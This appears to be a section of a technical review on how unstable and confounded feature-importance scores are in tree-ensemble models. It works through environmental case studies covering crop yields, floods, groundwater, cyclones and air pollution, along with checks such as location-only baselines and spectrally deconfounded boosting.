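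The survey counts a table as unstable if it has one unstable pair, even if neither predictor is important, so it does not show that 68% of published rankings are misleading. The researchers consider 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models would detect a pair with a true rate of exactly 10% only a third of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% would pass the threshold 7.5% of the time, and a table with ten such pairs would have about a 54% chance of being wrongly counted as unstable if the pairs were independent. Wide tables contain many more pairs than that, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

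Rankings by other importance scores are no more stable. On the tumor data, 41% of all pairs of predictors were unstable by SHAP values and 91% by permutation importance. These figures are inflated because each model had its own split into training and test rows. In a similar experiment with SHAP values, fixing the test rows lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

Explanations of single predictions can change too. One simulation of loan applications used five income measures, each correlated at 0.7 with the others. For 43% of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used. A forecaster who names the main cause of one day's flood warning could face the same problem if the data include several overlapping rainfall measures.

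### What each remedy gives up

Averaging over retrained models is the most direct remedy. To put two predictors in the right order 95% of the time, an analyst needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the predictors' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their difference from model to model. That is 11 models if the gap is half a standard deviation, and 120 if it is 0.15 of one, as it was for the perimeter and area of the tumor nuclei. With averages of 25 models, the order of that pair still flipped 30% of the time. The paper reports no flips with averages of 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average was probably the same.

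Resampling the rows that the SHAP values explain is not enough if the model stays the same. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the rate of flips within groups was 18.8% with resampling, compared with 18.7% for an ordinary single model. Averaging over 25 retrained models reduced it to 3.7%.

The averaged score no longer describes the model that an agency runs. It may credit gauge 2 even if the operational model never uses gauge 2, which would mislead someone tracing a faulty forecast. The agency can avoid this by forecasting with the average of all the models. SHAP values add up across models, so if every model uses the same rule for hidden predictors and the same background data, the averaged values are exactly the SHAP values of the averaged forecast. The agency then has to maintain 25 models instead of one.

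Averaging also cannot distinguish a cause from a predictor closely correlated with it, as the credit given to the idle predictor shows. Switching to the conditional rule for hidden predictors does not solve the problem in every case either. Caraker and colleagues prove that the same impossibility holds for conditional SHAP values when two predictors have equal effects and symmetric causal positions, though their experiments did not test the conditional rule.

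Group scores avoid dividing credit arbitrarily among correlated predictors, as they do with permutation. For SHAP values, the analyst adds the members' values for each row, then averages the absolute values of these sums across rows. Adding the members' global scores would overstate the group's importance whenever its members push a prediction in opposite directions. The group score doesn't show which member matters. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping predictors at a correlation threshold of 0.5. In a weather table, that could put temperature, sunshine and evaporation in one group, which may be too broad to be useful. Removing all but one member of each group before training also makes the ranking steadier, but it changes the model and may discard useful information.

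Another option is to keep separate scores and report a tie wherever the order is uncertain. This gives up completeness, because some pairs of predictors are left unranked. Caraker and colleagues' test takes the average difference between two predictors' scores over at least five retrained models and divides it by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the two predictors count as tied.

A test result above 1.96 concerns the order of the average scores, which a single model can still reverse. The researchers equate such a result with a flip rate of at most about 2.5% for single models, but their own formula gives a rate of $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $Z$ is the test result, $M$ the number of models and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function. With a result of exactly 1.96, a single retrained model would reverse the order 19% of the time if the test used five models and 35% of the time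 if it used 25. An analyst who plans to publish the ranking from a single model should therefore check how often the order changed among the retrained models, whatever the test result.

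## Location, season and the choice of test data in environmental models

Averaging over 25 retrained models makes an importance ranking more stable, but it cannot correct an error that they all share. A common error of this kind in environmental work occurs when the test rows come from the same places and weeks as the training rows. A predictor can then score highly in every retrained model just because its value indicates where or when someone took the measurement.

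### How random test rows leak information

Measurements from nearby places or days tend to be alike, which statisticians call autocorrelation. One weather system can cover a whole region, and neighboring fields often lie on the same rock. Wet soil takes weeks to dry, so Tuesday's river flow is a good guess for Wednesday's. Cross-validation with random folds (randomly chosen parts of the data) can test the model on Wednesday after training it on Tuesday and Thursday, or on one field after training it on the fields either side. The training data then already contain most of the information needed to predict the test values.

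To exploit the similarity between nearby rows, the model needs columns that show which training rows are close to the test row. Coordinates and dates show this directly. Elevation, average temperature and clay content from a coarse soil map also change smoothly across a landscape, and two or three of them together can identify a single valley. Such columns act as proxies for location, so they can stand in for unmeasured factors that differ from place to place.

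Suppose a region has 50 valleys with 20 fields each. Yields differ between valleys because of unmeasured drainage (variance 4), and between fields because of fertiliser (variance 2) and chance (variance 2). The table has columns for fertiliser and elevation. Elevation is unrelated to drainage, but each valley has its own elevation, so a flexible model can learn each valley's average yield from it. With five random folds, a test field has about 16 training fields in its own valley. If the analyst leaves out whole valleys instead, the model predicts a new valley's average yield from the training valley with the nearest elevation, which is no better than picking a training valley at random.

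| Test data | $R^2$ | Permutation score of elevation | Permutation score of fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fields | 0.73 | 8 | 4 |
| Whole valleys | −0.27 | 0 | 4 |

$R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the model explains, and it is negative when the model predicts worse than the average would. The two rows describe practically the same model tested on different fields, and the choice of fields determines whether elevation ranks first or last. A model trained without elevation would have an $R^2$ of 0.25 in both tests, so dropping elevation, the top-ranked predictor in one test, would make predictions for new valleys much better.

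Gain and SHAP values would not reveal the leak, because neither is calculated from the yields of the test fields. The leak can also add trees to a boosted model. An analyst who chooses the number of trees by the error on randomly held-out rows will keep adding them, because each tree that isolates another valley lowers that error.

Place and season can be hard to separate even with careful testing. *Spatial prediction of environmental processes using random forests* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes an air-pollution survey in Blantyre, Malawi. Researchers visited 7,173 households in 72 neighborhoods over about ten months, each on a single day. For convenience, they surveyed nearby neighborhoods close together in time. The highest concentrations of fine particles were recorded in the south and east of the city in September 2019. The survey design makes it impossible to separate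 the effect of place from that of month, so a model with columns for both could attribute the high concentrations to either.

Lee and colleagues wanted to estimate pollution for the 3,950 households without usable readings, which lay in the same neighborhoods as the others. They compared several ways of adapting random forests to spatial data, in simulations and on the Blantyre survey, and found that adding smooth functions of location as extra predictors performed consistently well. A location proxy is therefore a good predictor for filling gaps on a map, but it is misleading to treat its importance score as evidence about soil, weather or crops.

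### Portraits and paintings as predictors

Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019) tested the extreme case, in which the predictors have no meaning. In *A Note on Knowledge Discovery and Machine Learning in Digital Soil Mapping*, they accurately predicted the organic carbon content of soil from "pseudo-covariates" in a hypothetical case study. According to ISRIC (2021), the soil-information institute where one of the team works, these predictors were pictures of pedometricians, who apply statistics to soil.

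In ecology, Fourcade and colleagues (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, found that models could predict where species live from paintings instead of environmental maps. They were concerned that ecologists often reuse the same standard climate variables without considering what a species needs, then rely on evaluation metrics that may not reveal a poor choice.

The likely explanation is the same as in the valley example. A picture laid over a map gives every location a brightness value, and nearby locations usually have similar values. Several pictures together give each district its own combination of values, which a tree can use to identify the location.

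An importance chart for such a soil model would rank the portraits, and one of them would come first. Its score would correctly measure how much the model relies on that portrait. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that finding patterns for prediction is not the same as discovering knowledge about soil. Their example proves that accuracy alone cannot show that predictors are meaningful. It does not show how much of the accuracy of an ordinary soil map, built from terrain and climate data, arises in the same way.

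### Maize yields with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the correct importance ranking for real harvests. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, therefore trained random forests to predict maize yields simulated by a process-based crop model, which computes growth from photosynthesis, respiration and water supply. They could then check the importance scores against how the crop model works.

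The simulations covered the world's maize areas from 1948 to 2008 and gave about 1.5 million training rows. The 37 predictors were monthly rainfall, temperature and solar radiation, starting three months before sowing, and seven measures of extremes such as the number of unusually warm days. The target was the yield anomaly, the difference between a year's yield and the smooth trend for that grid cell. Sweet and colleagues set aside the last six years and two whole regions for a final test. They divided the remaining rows into 20 folds in six ways:

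- **Random:** rows assigned by chance.
- **Temporal:** blocks of consecutive years.
- **Latitude:** bands with equal numbers of rows.
- **Spatial clusters:** groups of neighboring places.
- **Spatiotemporal clusters:** groups of rows close in both place and year.
- **Feature clusters:** groups of rows with similar values of the 37 climate predictors, wherever and whenever they occurred.

Random folds gave an $R^2$ of 0.82, and the other five ways of choosing folds gave lower estimates. A forest retrained on all 20 folds then had an $R^2$ of 0.43 on unseen years, 0.57 in unseen regions and 0.40 on unseen years in unseen regions. With yields from a second crop model, random folds gave an estimate of 0.62, but the $R^2$ on unseen years and regions was 0.25.

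The team also calculated permutation scores on each test fold. Under all six schemes, rainfall in the second and third months after sowing, radiation in the third month after sowing and the number of warm days scored highly. The results differed most for radiation in the third month *before* sowing. With random folds, it ranked fifth of the 37 predictors, above radiation in any other month. With feature clusters, it fell to the bottom third, and radiation in the third month after sowing ranked fifth.

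The crop model's mechanism makes the low rank more plausible. Sunshine before sowing can affect the simulated crop only through the water and heat left in the soil, whereas sunshine during growth drives photosynthesis directly. Sweet and colleagues then removed all three predictors for that month and retrained the forests. Accuracy fell in cross-validation and rose on unseen years and regions, but both changes were small, so the test supports the lower rank without proving that the predictor was spurious. The forests may also have recovered some of the lost information from weather in neighboring months.

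A location proxy could help predict yield anomalies, even though they leave out a place's average yield, because it could indicate how yields there respond to weather, for instance whether a wet month helps or harms. Sweet and colleagues note that pre-sowing radiation has a fairly low correlation with the anomalies, so its value must come from interactions with other predictors, which fits this explanation.

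It would also explain a result that suggests holding out whole years does not solve the problem. The rankings from temporal and random folds had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.71 for those from feature clusters and random folds. Leaving out years removes the neighboring days and seasons from the training data, but the forest still trains on the same places in other years.

Sweet and colleagues also repeated the work using each fold type to choose the settings and at most 20 predictors. Forests tuned with temporal folds or feature clusters had a median $R^2$ of 0.42 on unseen years and regions, compared with 0.37 for random folds. The 0.42 is only slightly above the 0.40 of the untuned forest with all 37 predictors. Forests tuned with spatial or spatiotemporal clusters did worse than those tuned with random folds, so a stricter scheme doesn't always give a better model.

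### What the random-fold ranking describes

One defense of random folds is that the ranking described the forest accurately, and the only doubt was how well the forest represented the crop. Checks by Sweet and colleagues partly support this. The training data differed by only about 5% from one fold to the next, and the forests' built-in importance scores, which do not depend on test data, were nearly identical under all six schemes. The rankings differed because each scheme scored the predictors on different test rows.

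The difference might have come from the impossible rows that shuffling creates. To test this, Sweet and colleagues scored the predictors with random folds but shuffled values only within feature clusters, which swaps values between similar climates and mostly avoids such rows. The scores hardly changed, so impossible rows do not explain the difference. They conclude that the random-fold scores may reflect the fitted model accurately, and that random folds may be the best choice for finding bias or faults in it. They favor feature clusters for studying the crop itself.

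Their preferred explanation is that feature clusters force the forest to extrapolate to unfamiliar climates, where a predictor no longer improves accuracy if it helped only by matching rows to similar training rows. They did not test this directly. They also suggest that pre-sowing radiation might predict well globally but poorly within one climate. The replacement experiment seems to count against that, because the scores stayed high when it swapped values only within clusters.

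On this account, each ranking measures a different kind of predictive value. Random folds show how much a predictor helps with rows that resemble the training data, while feature clusters show how much it helps in conditions that the training data do not cover. An agency that fills gaps between its own gauges needs the ranking from random folds, while a scientist looking for the drivers of yield needs something closer to the ranking from feature clusters.

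Random folds also make the scores look more certain than they are. The scores varied least from fold to fold under this scheme, as expected when the folds are so alike, but analysts often interpret small variation as low uncertainty. With feature clusters, the importance of warm days rose steadily with the average number of warm days in the fold, up to about 40, a pattern that random folds average out.

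The experiment covered only random forests and permutation scores. The team also did not put the predictors on a common scale before clustering, so those with the largest numerical values probably dominated the clusters.

### Floods on rivers that are already in the training data

Many flood models share the weakness of temporal folds, because analysts test them on later floods in the same rivers used for training. Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, trained random forests on winter floods from 134 nearly natural UK catchments, the areas that drain into each river, to predict peak daily flow per unit of catchment area. They trained the models on floods from 1969 to 2010 and tested them on floods from 2011 to 2021.

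They added predictors in groups and measured the accuracy after each step. A forest that used only latitude and longitude already had an $R^2$ of 0.66. Adding the type of weather pattern over Britain on the day of the flood and the three days before did not improve accuracy in most regions. Catchment properties, weather on the day and rainfall on preceding days raised the national model's $R^2$ to 0.84.

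Because every river appears in the training data, the forest can use a river's coordinates to identify it and learn how large its floods usually are, even though the coordinates contain no information about any particular storm. The results for single rivers suggest that much of the overall accuracy comes from differences in typical flood size between rivers. In southwest England and south Wales, the regional model had an $R^2$ of about 0.82 over all floods, but its $R^2$ for individual rivers ranged from −0.94 to 0.69.

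Ford and colleagues dropped the coordinates from their final model because coordinates act mainly as "spatial proxies". They also dropped the weather patterns, then removed predictors that largely duplicated others. Accuracy stayed at 0.83. The aridity index (the ratio of potential evaporation to rainfall) now had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, ahead of rain on the day of the flood.

The aridity index has one fixed value for each river, so it can identify a river nearly as well as the coordinates did. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that it captures broad geographical gradients that latitude and longitude may have represented before. They prefer it because it has a physical meaning, since wet catchments turn more of a storm's rain into runoff. The index may help the forest both by identifying rivers and by describing how they respond to rain, but splitting the training and test data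 by year cannot separate these effects. Leaving whole rivers out of training would be a better test, because aridity could then help only if its relation to flood size carried over to those rivers.

Three other catchment properties in the full set (the runoff ratio, the baseflow index and the sensitivity of flow to rainfall) are calculated from the river's own flow record. They may describe a catchment well, but they are unavailable for rivers without a gauge.

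The rankings also differed between regional models. Rain on the day was prominent nearly everywhere, but in central, eastern and southeastern England fixed properties such as baseflow, area or elevation ranked higher. The central and eastern model had an $R^2$ of only 0.33, so its ranking describes a weak model. Ford writes in *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a European Geosciences Union blog post about the project, that the most important features could change after adding predictors, altering the model setup, changing the spatial scale or switching to another interpretation method.

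When groups of features are added in sequence, the credit each group receives depends on the order, as it does with split gain. Latitude and longitude came first and received credit for all the information they share with aridity, elevation and the other fixed properties. If those properties had come first, the coordinates might have added almost nothing.

### Distance to a coal-ash pond, and a test with boosted trees

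The environmental results so far all come from random forests or from models whose type matters little to the argument. Karim, Nojabaei and Foroutan (November 2026) included gradient boosting in *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard*, a study of contaminated groundwater at four sites in Virginia where power stations had stored coal ash. They combined the metal concentrations at each monitoring well into one hazard index, interpolated it between wells, and classed a quarter of each site as lower hazard and the rest as higher hazard. They then trained six kinds of classifier to predict the class of each small square of land from 65 predictors, 39 from satellite images of vegetation and 26 describing soil, climate, terrain and land cover.

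The team tested the models on blocks of land 640 meters wide, with a 160-meter buffer around them. They then retrained the forest on parts of the predictor set and on a single column, the distance to the nearest ash pond or landfill. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Site | All predictors | Environment only | Vegetation only | Distance only |
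|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.787 | 0.778 | 0.698 | 0.082 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
| C | 0.423 | 0.535 | 0.198 | 0.163 |
| D | 0.671 | 0.670 | 0.549 | 0.262 |

At site B, distance alone, a single measure of location, had a higher kappa than any set of environmental measurements. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.787 against 0.800 for the environmental predictors, but a model that assigned every square to the higher class would score 0.737. At the other three sites, distance alone was much weaker than the full set of predictors.

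Location may still have mattered at those sites. The leading predictors were mostly coarse maps of soil texture, surface temperature and elevation. The soil data have a resolution of 250 meters and the temperature data a resolution of one kilometer, and both vary smoothly across a site. The target is smooth too, because the team interpolated it from a few dozen wells at most. Karim and colleagues point out that smooth predictors can reproduce a smooth target by acting as proxies for location, without any causal link to the groundwater. Blocks of 640 meters may be too small to prevent this if the hazard surface changes over longer distances.

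At site B, land surface temperature had the highest importance score, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.172. However, the forest assigned almost every test square to the higher-hazard class, so the score shows only which feature a nearly useless model relied on most.

A feature that carries a real signal can also rank low in importance. Near the wells, higher metal levels coincided with lower vegetation indices in 24 of 33 combinations of metal and site, yet the vegetation indices and their changes over time accounted for only 14% to 17% of the total SHAP importance. The coarse maps reproduced the interpolated hazard better, so the vegetation indices could add little.

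Gradient boosting was the best classifier on average within the sites, with a mean kappa of 0.559, compared with 0.512 for the forest. When the team trained on three sites and tested on the fourth, no classifier's kappa exceeded 0.143 at any site. The boosted model's learned relationships were therefore as local as the forest's. Karim and colleagues calculated importance scores only for the forest, and Sweet, Ford, Lee and their colleagues tested no boosted models. The leak depends on the test rows and on smooth predictors, not on how a model combines its trees, so boosted rankings should also change with the test data. These studies do not show by how much.

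### Checks for location and season

The test data should differ from the training data in the same way as the cases where the analyst will use the model or its scores.

| Intended use | Rows to leave out together |
|---|---|
| Filling gaps between existing sites in the same period | Random rows, if the gaps are as close to measured sites as the test rows are |
| Predicting future years at known sites | Whole years |
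| Predicting at new sites | Whole sites or regions |
| Looking for physical drivers | Clusters of similar conditions |

The same division of the data should be used to choose settings, predictors and the number of trees. Otherwise the leak affects the model before the final test. Calculating permutation scores under at least two schemes is also useful. In Sweet and colleagues' experiment, rainfall soon after sowing scored highly under all six schemes, which is a better reason to trust it than a single ranking. A predictor that ranks high under random folds but low under feature clusters, as pre-sowing radiation did, is a candidate for removal, after which the model can be tested again on unseen places and years.

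A location-only baseline takes little work. The analyst trains a model on only the coordinates, or the distance to a known source, and compares its performance with the full model's. If the two are close, the environmental predictors may mainly be identifying locations. For floods or pollution at fixed sites, accuracy calculated within each site gives similar information, because a model cannot improve it just by identifying the site.

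A meaningless map, such as a photograph laid over the study area, can also serve as a check. Its values vary smoothly across space, so they can identify a place, whereas shuffling a soil column destroys that pattern. If the photograph ranks among the leading predictors, the real maps that score no higher may also get their importance from location.

If coordinates stay in the model, their credit is easier to interpret as a single score. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SX-GeoTree*, describe GeoShapley, a variant of the Shapley formula that treats all location columns as one player. This avoids dividing credit arbitrarily between latitude and longitude, but elevation and aridity keep any credit they receive for indicating location.

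A strict test can also show that a model predicts too poorly for its importance scores to be interpreted. When Sweet and colleagues used spatial clusters to choose settings and predictors, the forests' importance scores changed greatly, but the forests predicted so badly that the team drew no conclusions from the scores. An analyst who finds an $R^2$ near zero on unseen regions needs more sites or better predictors before any importance ranking is worth reporting.

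## From a predictor's score to an environmental cause

A model that predicts well in years and regions outside its training data has learned a pattern that holds widely, but the pattern need not be causal. Carbon monoxide can predict smoke particles in city after city because burning fuel produces both, even if the gas has no effect on the particles. Many environmental studies still infer what drives rainfall, vegetation or pollution from a boosted model's importance scores, and some advise planners based on those inferences.

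### What researchers have concluded from the scores

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Leading role of Saharan dust on tropical cyclone rainfall in the Atlantic Basin*, used XGBoost to predict the average rain rate within 600 km of the center of Atlantic cyclones. Each row is a storm's position at one six-hour step between 2003 and 2021. The predictors include sea surface temperature, humidity, winds, month, latitude, longitude and dust optical depth, which measures how much light the dust in the air blocks. In cross-validation with five random folds, the $R^2$ was about 0.6. Adding dust lowered the average error by about 0.03 mm per hour, leaving an error of 0.61 over the open ocean and 0.79 within 250 km of a coast.

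Dust had the highest mean absolute SHAP value. When Zhu and colleagues removed month, latitude and longitude, which have no direct physical effect on rain, dust stayed first but the $R^2$ fell by about 0.2. The SHAP values for dust peak at an optical depth of 0.06 and turn negative above about 0.085. They interpret this curve as a change of mechanism, in which a little dust helps clouds form ice and rain but thick dust shades the ocean and stabilizes the air. The model's inputs don't include cloud droplets or sunlight, so this explanation comes from earlier simulations and theory, and the curve is at most consistent with it.

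The falling part of the curve could also come from the dry, stable air that carries Saharan dust, which suppresses rain by itself, as Zhu and colleagues point out in their introduction. Their humidity columns average over hundreds of kilometers, so some of the effect attributed to dust may come from dryness those columns miss. Rain also washes dust out of the air. The team tried to limit this problem by measuring dust six hours earlier and at least 200 km from the storm's center. That probably reduces the problem without removing it, since a cyclone rains for days.

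The team also left out each of the 319 storms in turn and predicted its total rain, with an $R^2$ of 0.68. A long storm has a high total whatever its rain rate, so storm length probably accounts for part of that figure.

In *Using Shapley additive explanations to interpret extreme gradient boosting predictions*, Batunacun, Wieland and colleagues (2021) studied Xilingol, a 206,000 km² region of Inner Mongolia. Their XGBoost classifier predicts which square kilometers of grassland newly degraded between 2000 and 2015. Its roughly 20 predictors cover climate, terrain, sheep density, population, economic output, a proxy for conservation policy, and distances to towns, roads, mines and other types of land. Four predictors accounted for 99% of the degradation dynamics, and the team mapped the leading one at each location as the primary driver there. They introduce SHAP as a way to describe the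 "complex causal relationship between driving forces and the prediction target".

At one example location, the largest SHAP value belongs to the change in distance to the nearest dense grass. The team measured these distances on land-use maps for 2000 and 2015, and also used land-use maps to define degradation. If a square of dense grass thins out, its distance to dense grass rises from zero by definition. This column can therefore record the degradation itself, and a model could use it to predict very accurately without revealing why the grass thinned. The table has a similar column for moderately dense grass.

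The overlap between predictor and target is more obvious in a study of air pollution in Beijing. In *The Quest for the Best Explanation* (2025), researchers at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki used XGBoost models to predict hourly PM2.5, the concentration of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometers, at 12 stations, with an $R^2$ above 0.93. PM10, which counts all particles up to 10 micrometers, and carbon monoxide ranked highest by both gain and SHAP. The researchers note that PM2.5 is a part of PM10, so the top predictor partly contains the target, but they still describe temperature and PM10 as "the main drivers of PM2.5 in Beijing". They also suggest that, when the model forecasts a spike, planners could use SHAP values to identify the pollutants behind it, such as carbon monoxide, and then choose traffic controls or industrial rules.

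Some researchers are more careful, at least in places. In *Spatiotemporal Dynamics, Climate Lag Effects, and Environmental Associations of Vegetation Cover*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) predicted vegetation cover on the Western Sichuan Plateau. On spatially separate test samples, the $R^2$ was 0.22 with climate predictors alone, 0.57 after adding terrain and 0.64 after also adding land cover. Elevation received 39% of the SHAP importance and mean temperature 10%. Feng and colleagues warn that this does not mean elevation affects vegetation more than climate does. Temperature and moisture both change with height, and the elevation map is more detailed than the climate maps, so elevation may score higher partly because it captures temperature differences in finer detail. In their discussion, however, they write that the same analysis "revealed a strong controlling effect of topography",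 and then recommend where to concentrate conservation.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Heterogeneity and Drivers of Heavy Metals in Soils and Sediments*, interpreted SHAP importance cautiously throughout their analysis of 213 samples from a Tibetan river basin. The density of motorcycle repair shops accounted for 35.3% of the SHAP importance for chromium, and they call this an association. Their models were also weak, with $R^2$ between 0.36 and 0.45 even after the team tried three ways of splitting the data for each metal and kept the one that scored best on the test rows. Separate models for soils and sediments did worse than predicting the mean.

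The wording of such results often determines how readers interpret them. *A globally consistent negative effect of edge on aboveground forest biomass* uses XGBoost specifically to identify "primary drivers of variation", not to predict. *Predicting Bulk Average Velocity with Rigid Vegetation in Open Channels*, a hydraulics paper, states that "SHAP provides the causality of predictions". Taken literally, that is defensible because, as Janzing and colleagues argued, a model's inputs do cause its output. But readers will take "drivers" of forest biomass to mean causes in the forest, not inputs that affect a fitted model's output.

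### A predictor that earns all the credit and changes nothing

Suppose that coal boilers cause a city's smog and nobody records how much coal they burn. PM2.5 is 120 µg/m³ on the half of days when the boilers run hard and 60 µg/m³ on the others. A monitor records whether carbon monoxide is high or low. Carbon monoxide has no effect on PM2.5, but it is high on 90% of the heavy-burning days and 10% of the others. The only other predictor is whether the day falls on a weekend, which makes no difference to PM2.5.

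Coal is a hidden confounder here, an unmeasured cause of both the predictor and the target. A boosted model trained on enough days learns to predict 114 when carbon monoxide is high and 66 when it is low. Its $R^2$ is 0.64, about the same as for the cyclone and vegetation models. Carbon monoxide accounts for all the gain, and its SHAP value is +24 or −24 every day. Shuffling the column raises the squared error by 1,152, and retraining without it raises the error by 576. Weekends score zero, apart from noise. Held-out days give the same results because the boilers ran on those days too.

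The importance scores agree perfectly, but they do not show what would happen if someone changed the air. The table follows a heavy-burning day, when carbon monoxide is high.

| Action | Model's prediction | Actual PM2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 120 |
| A filter removes the extra carbon monoxide | 66 | 120 |
| The city shuts the boilers, and carbon monoxide falls | 66 | 60 |

The filter does nothing for PM2.5, although the model predicts a large improvement. Shutting the boilers lowers PM2.5, and the model predicts the drop fairly well because carbon monoxide falls along with the smoke. Traffic controls in Beijing could work for the same reason. The case for them depends on the analyst knowing from chemistry, not from the score, that engines emit both pollutants.

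If the city starts to record coal use, the retrained model splits on coal, its $R^2$ rises from 0.64 to 1, and the importance of carbon monoxide drops from 100% to zero, even though the air has not changed. We could not have predicted this from the first table, because the data would have been the same in a city where carbon monoxide itself produced smog on 90% of days when it was high and 10% of days when it was low.

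Confounding in real data is usually partial, and a linear case shows what determines its size. Let a predictor be $x = h + e$, where $h$ is the hidden cause and $e$ is independent variation, and let the target be $y = \beta x + \delta h + \text{noise}$. With plenty of data, the fitted slope approaches

$$\beta + \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The first term is the real effect. The second grows as the predictor correlates more strongly with the hidden cause. Adding rows or averaging over retrained models does not shrink it.

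Testing a model on other places helps only if the confounding differs there. In a city that heats with gas, high carbon monoxide would come from traffic, so a model trained on coal-burning cities would predict too much smog. If every city in the data burns coal, the test won't reveal this error.

An analyst who wants to learn about causes can at least leave out columns that cannot plausibly affect the target, such as PM10 in the Beijing model or the distance to dense grass in Xilingol. But this can distort the other columns' scores when the omitted column stands in for something unmeasured. If people burn more coal on still days, the wind's score in a model without carbon monoxide would include some of the coal's effect as well as the wind's own.

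### Checking scores against a watershed model

Researchers can change one input to a process-based model, such as the one that produced Sweet and colleagues' maize yields, and run it again to compare the input's importance score with the effect of the change.

Ding, Yu and Jia (2025), in *Exploring the Controlling Factors of Watershed Streamflow Variability*, trained XGBoost and a random forest on the inputs and outputs of the Soil and Water Assessment Tool (SWAT), which simulates how water moves through a watershed. XGBoost reproduced the streamflow better. By SHAP values, watershed area was the most important factor, and precipitation mattered more than temperature. In separate scenarios in which climate or land use changed, land-use change accounted for 55.71% of the change in streamflow and climate change for 44.27%.

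The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. With 300 mm of runoff a year, a watershed of 100 km² has an average flow of about 0.95 m³/s, and one of 1,000 km² has about 9.5 m³/s. If farmers clear land in the smaller watershed and runoff rises by 10%, its flow rises by only about 0.1 m³/s. Area therefore dominates any score calculated across watersheds of different sizes, but it cannot explain a change over time because it stays constant. A water manager who wants to know why a river has changed needs the scenario runs.

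Ding and colleagues used SHAP and the scenarios for different questions, so their work does not test one against the other. In their SHAP curves, forest contributes positively to streamflow when it covers between 30% and 50% of the land, and grassland does so below 50%. To test the forest curve, someone could raise the forest share in SWAT from 40% to 60%, keep the weather and soils fixed, and see whether the simulated flow falls as the curve implies. If it does not, the curve probably reflects other traits of the watersheds that have 40% forest.

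Air-quality researchers could do the same with a chemical transport model, which calculates how pollutants form and spread. They could train XGBoost on its output and compute the importance scores. They could then switch off coal burning and traffic in turn and see how closely each source's effect in the transport model matches the score of the column that represents it.

### Boosting that learns the suspicious patterns slowly

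Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, try to reduce hidden confounding during training. Their method relies on one assumption above all, that each hidden factor affects many of the recorded predictors. With $H$ for the hidden factors, they write

$$X = H\Gamma + E, \qquad Y = f_0(X) + H\delta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Gamma$ and $\delta$ hold the factors' effects on the predictors and the target, $E$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent variation, and $f_0$ is the effect they want to recover. Ordinary boosting aims at $f_0(X)$ plus the average hidden contribution given $X$, which is the mixture that misled the model of the coal city.

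If a factor affects most of the columns, those columns rise and fall together. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into patterns across its rows and gives each a strength $d_i$. Widely shared hidden factors show up in the strongest patterns. Each round of boosting then has an extra step:

1. Compute the residuals as usual.
2. Split the residuals into the same patterns and multiply pattern $i$ by a weight $w_i$. Leave any part that matches no pattern unchanged.
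3. Fit the next tree to these filtered residuals and add a shrunken copy of it.

The weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_r^2/\sigma_e^2)\,d_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_r^2/\sigma_e^2$ is the estimated size of the hidden contribution relative to the noise. Strong patterns get small weights, so the trees learn them slowly. For boosting with linear regressions in place of trees, the share of a pattern learned after $m$ rounds is exactly $1-(1-\nu w_i)^m$, with $\nu$ the learning rate. The table shows it for $\nu = 0.1$.

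| Pattern | Weight | After 50 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, ordinary boosting | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Weak pattern, spectral boosting | 0.9 | 99% | 100% |
| Strong pattern, spectral boosting | 0.01 | 5% | 63% |

After 50 rounds, the spectral version has learned nearly all of the weak pattern and hardly any of the strong one. After 1,000, it has learned most of the strong pattern too, so stopping early is essential. Ordinary cross-validation is a poor way to choose the stopping point because the same confounding is usually present in the training and test folds, so a model that fits it scores better. Nava and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the hidden contribution to each test prediction, which removes most of the scoring advantage of fitting it in the trees. They prove that the bias disappears in the limit for the linear version. For trees, the argument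 is heuristic and supported by simulations.

In one simulation, only four of 100 predictors affected the target, while 20 hidden factors affected both the predictors and the target. Standard boosting spread its split-based importance over many predictors, while the spectral version gave much more to the four that affected the target. The spectral version also drew flatter curves for predictors with no effect. Its advantage grew with the number of predictors and shrank when the hidden factors affected fewer of them. Without confounding, standard boosting did slightly better. When the hidden factor's effect on the target was purely quadratic, the basic spectral version did little better than standard boosting, and a version that allows for curved patterns did better than both.

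The case study uses the same 506 Boston house-price records on which shuffling had inflated the scores of a linear regression. Location affects both prices and most of the neighborhood measurements, so it is a hidden confounder in a model without coordinates. The researchers had the coordinates, so they built a reference model that combined boosted trees with a smooth term for latitude and longitude. They then fitted standard and spectral boosting without the coordinates. The mean squared difference from the reference model's predictions was 45.40 for standard boosting and 5.26 for spectral boosting, compared with a variance of about 84 in the prices.

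Nava and colleagues also compared effect curves, which show a model's average prediction when one predictor is set to the same value in every row. With standard boosting, predicted prices rose with the concentration of nitrogen oxides and then fell sharply. Moderate pollution is a sign of desirable urban neighborhoods, and the model had apparently used it as a proxy for location. With spectral boosting, predicted prices fell steadily as pollution rose, as they did in the reference model.

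The case study compares predictions and curves but does not test whether the importance ranking improved. The reference is also only another model, and its smooth spatial term can absorb part of a real pollution effect because pollution also varies smoothly across space.

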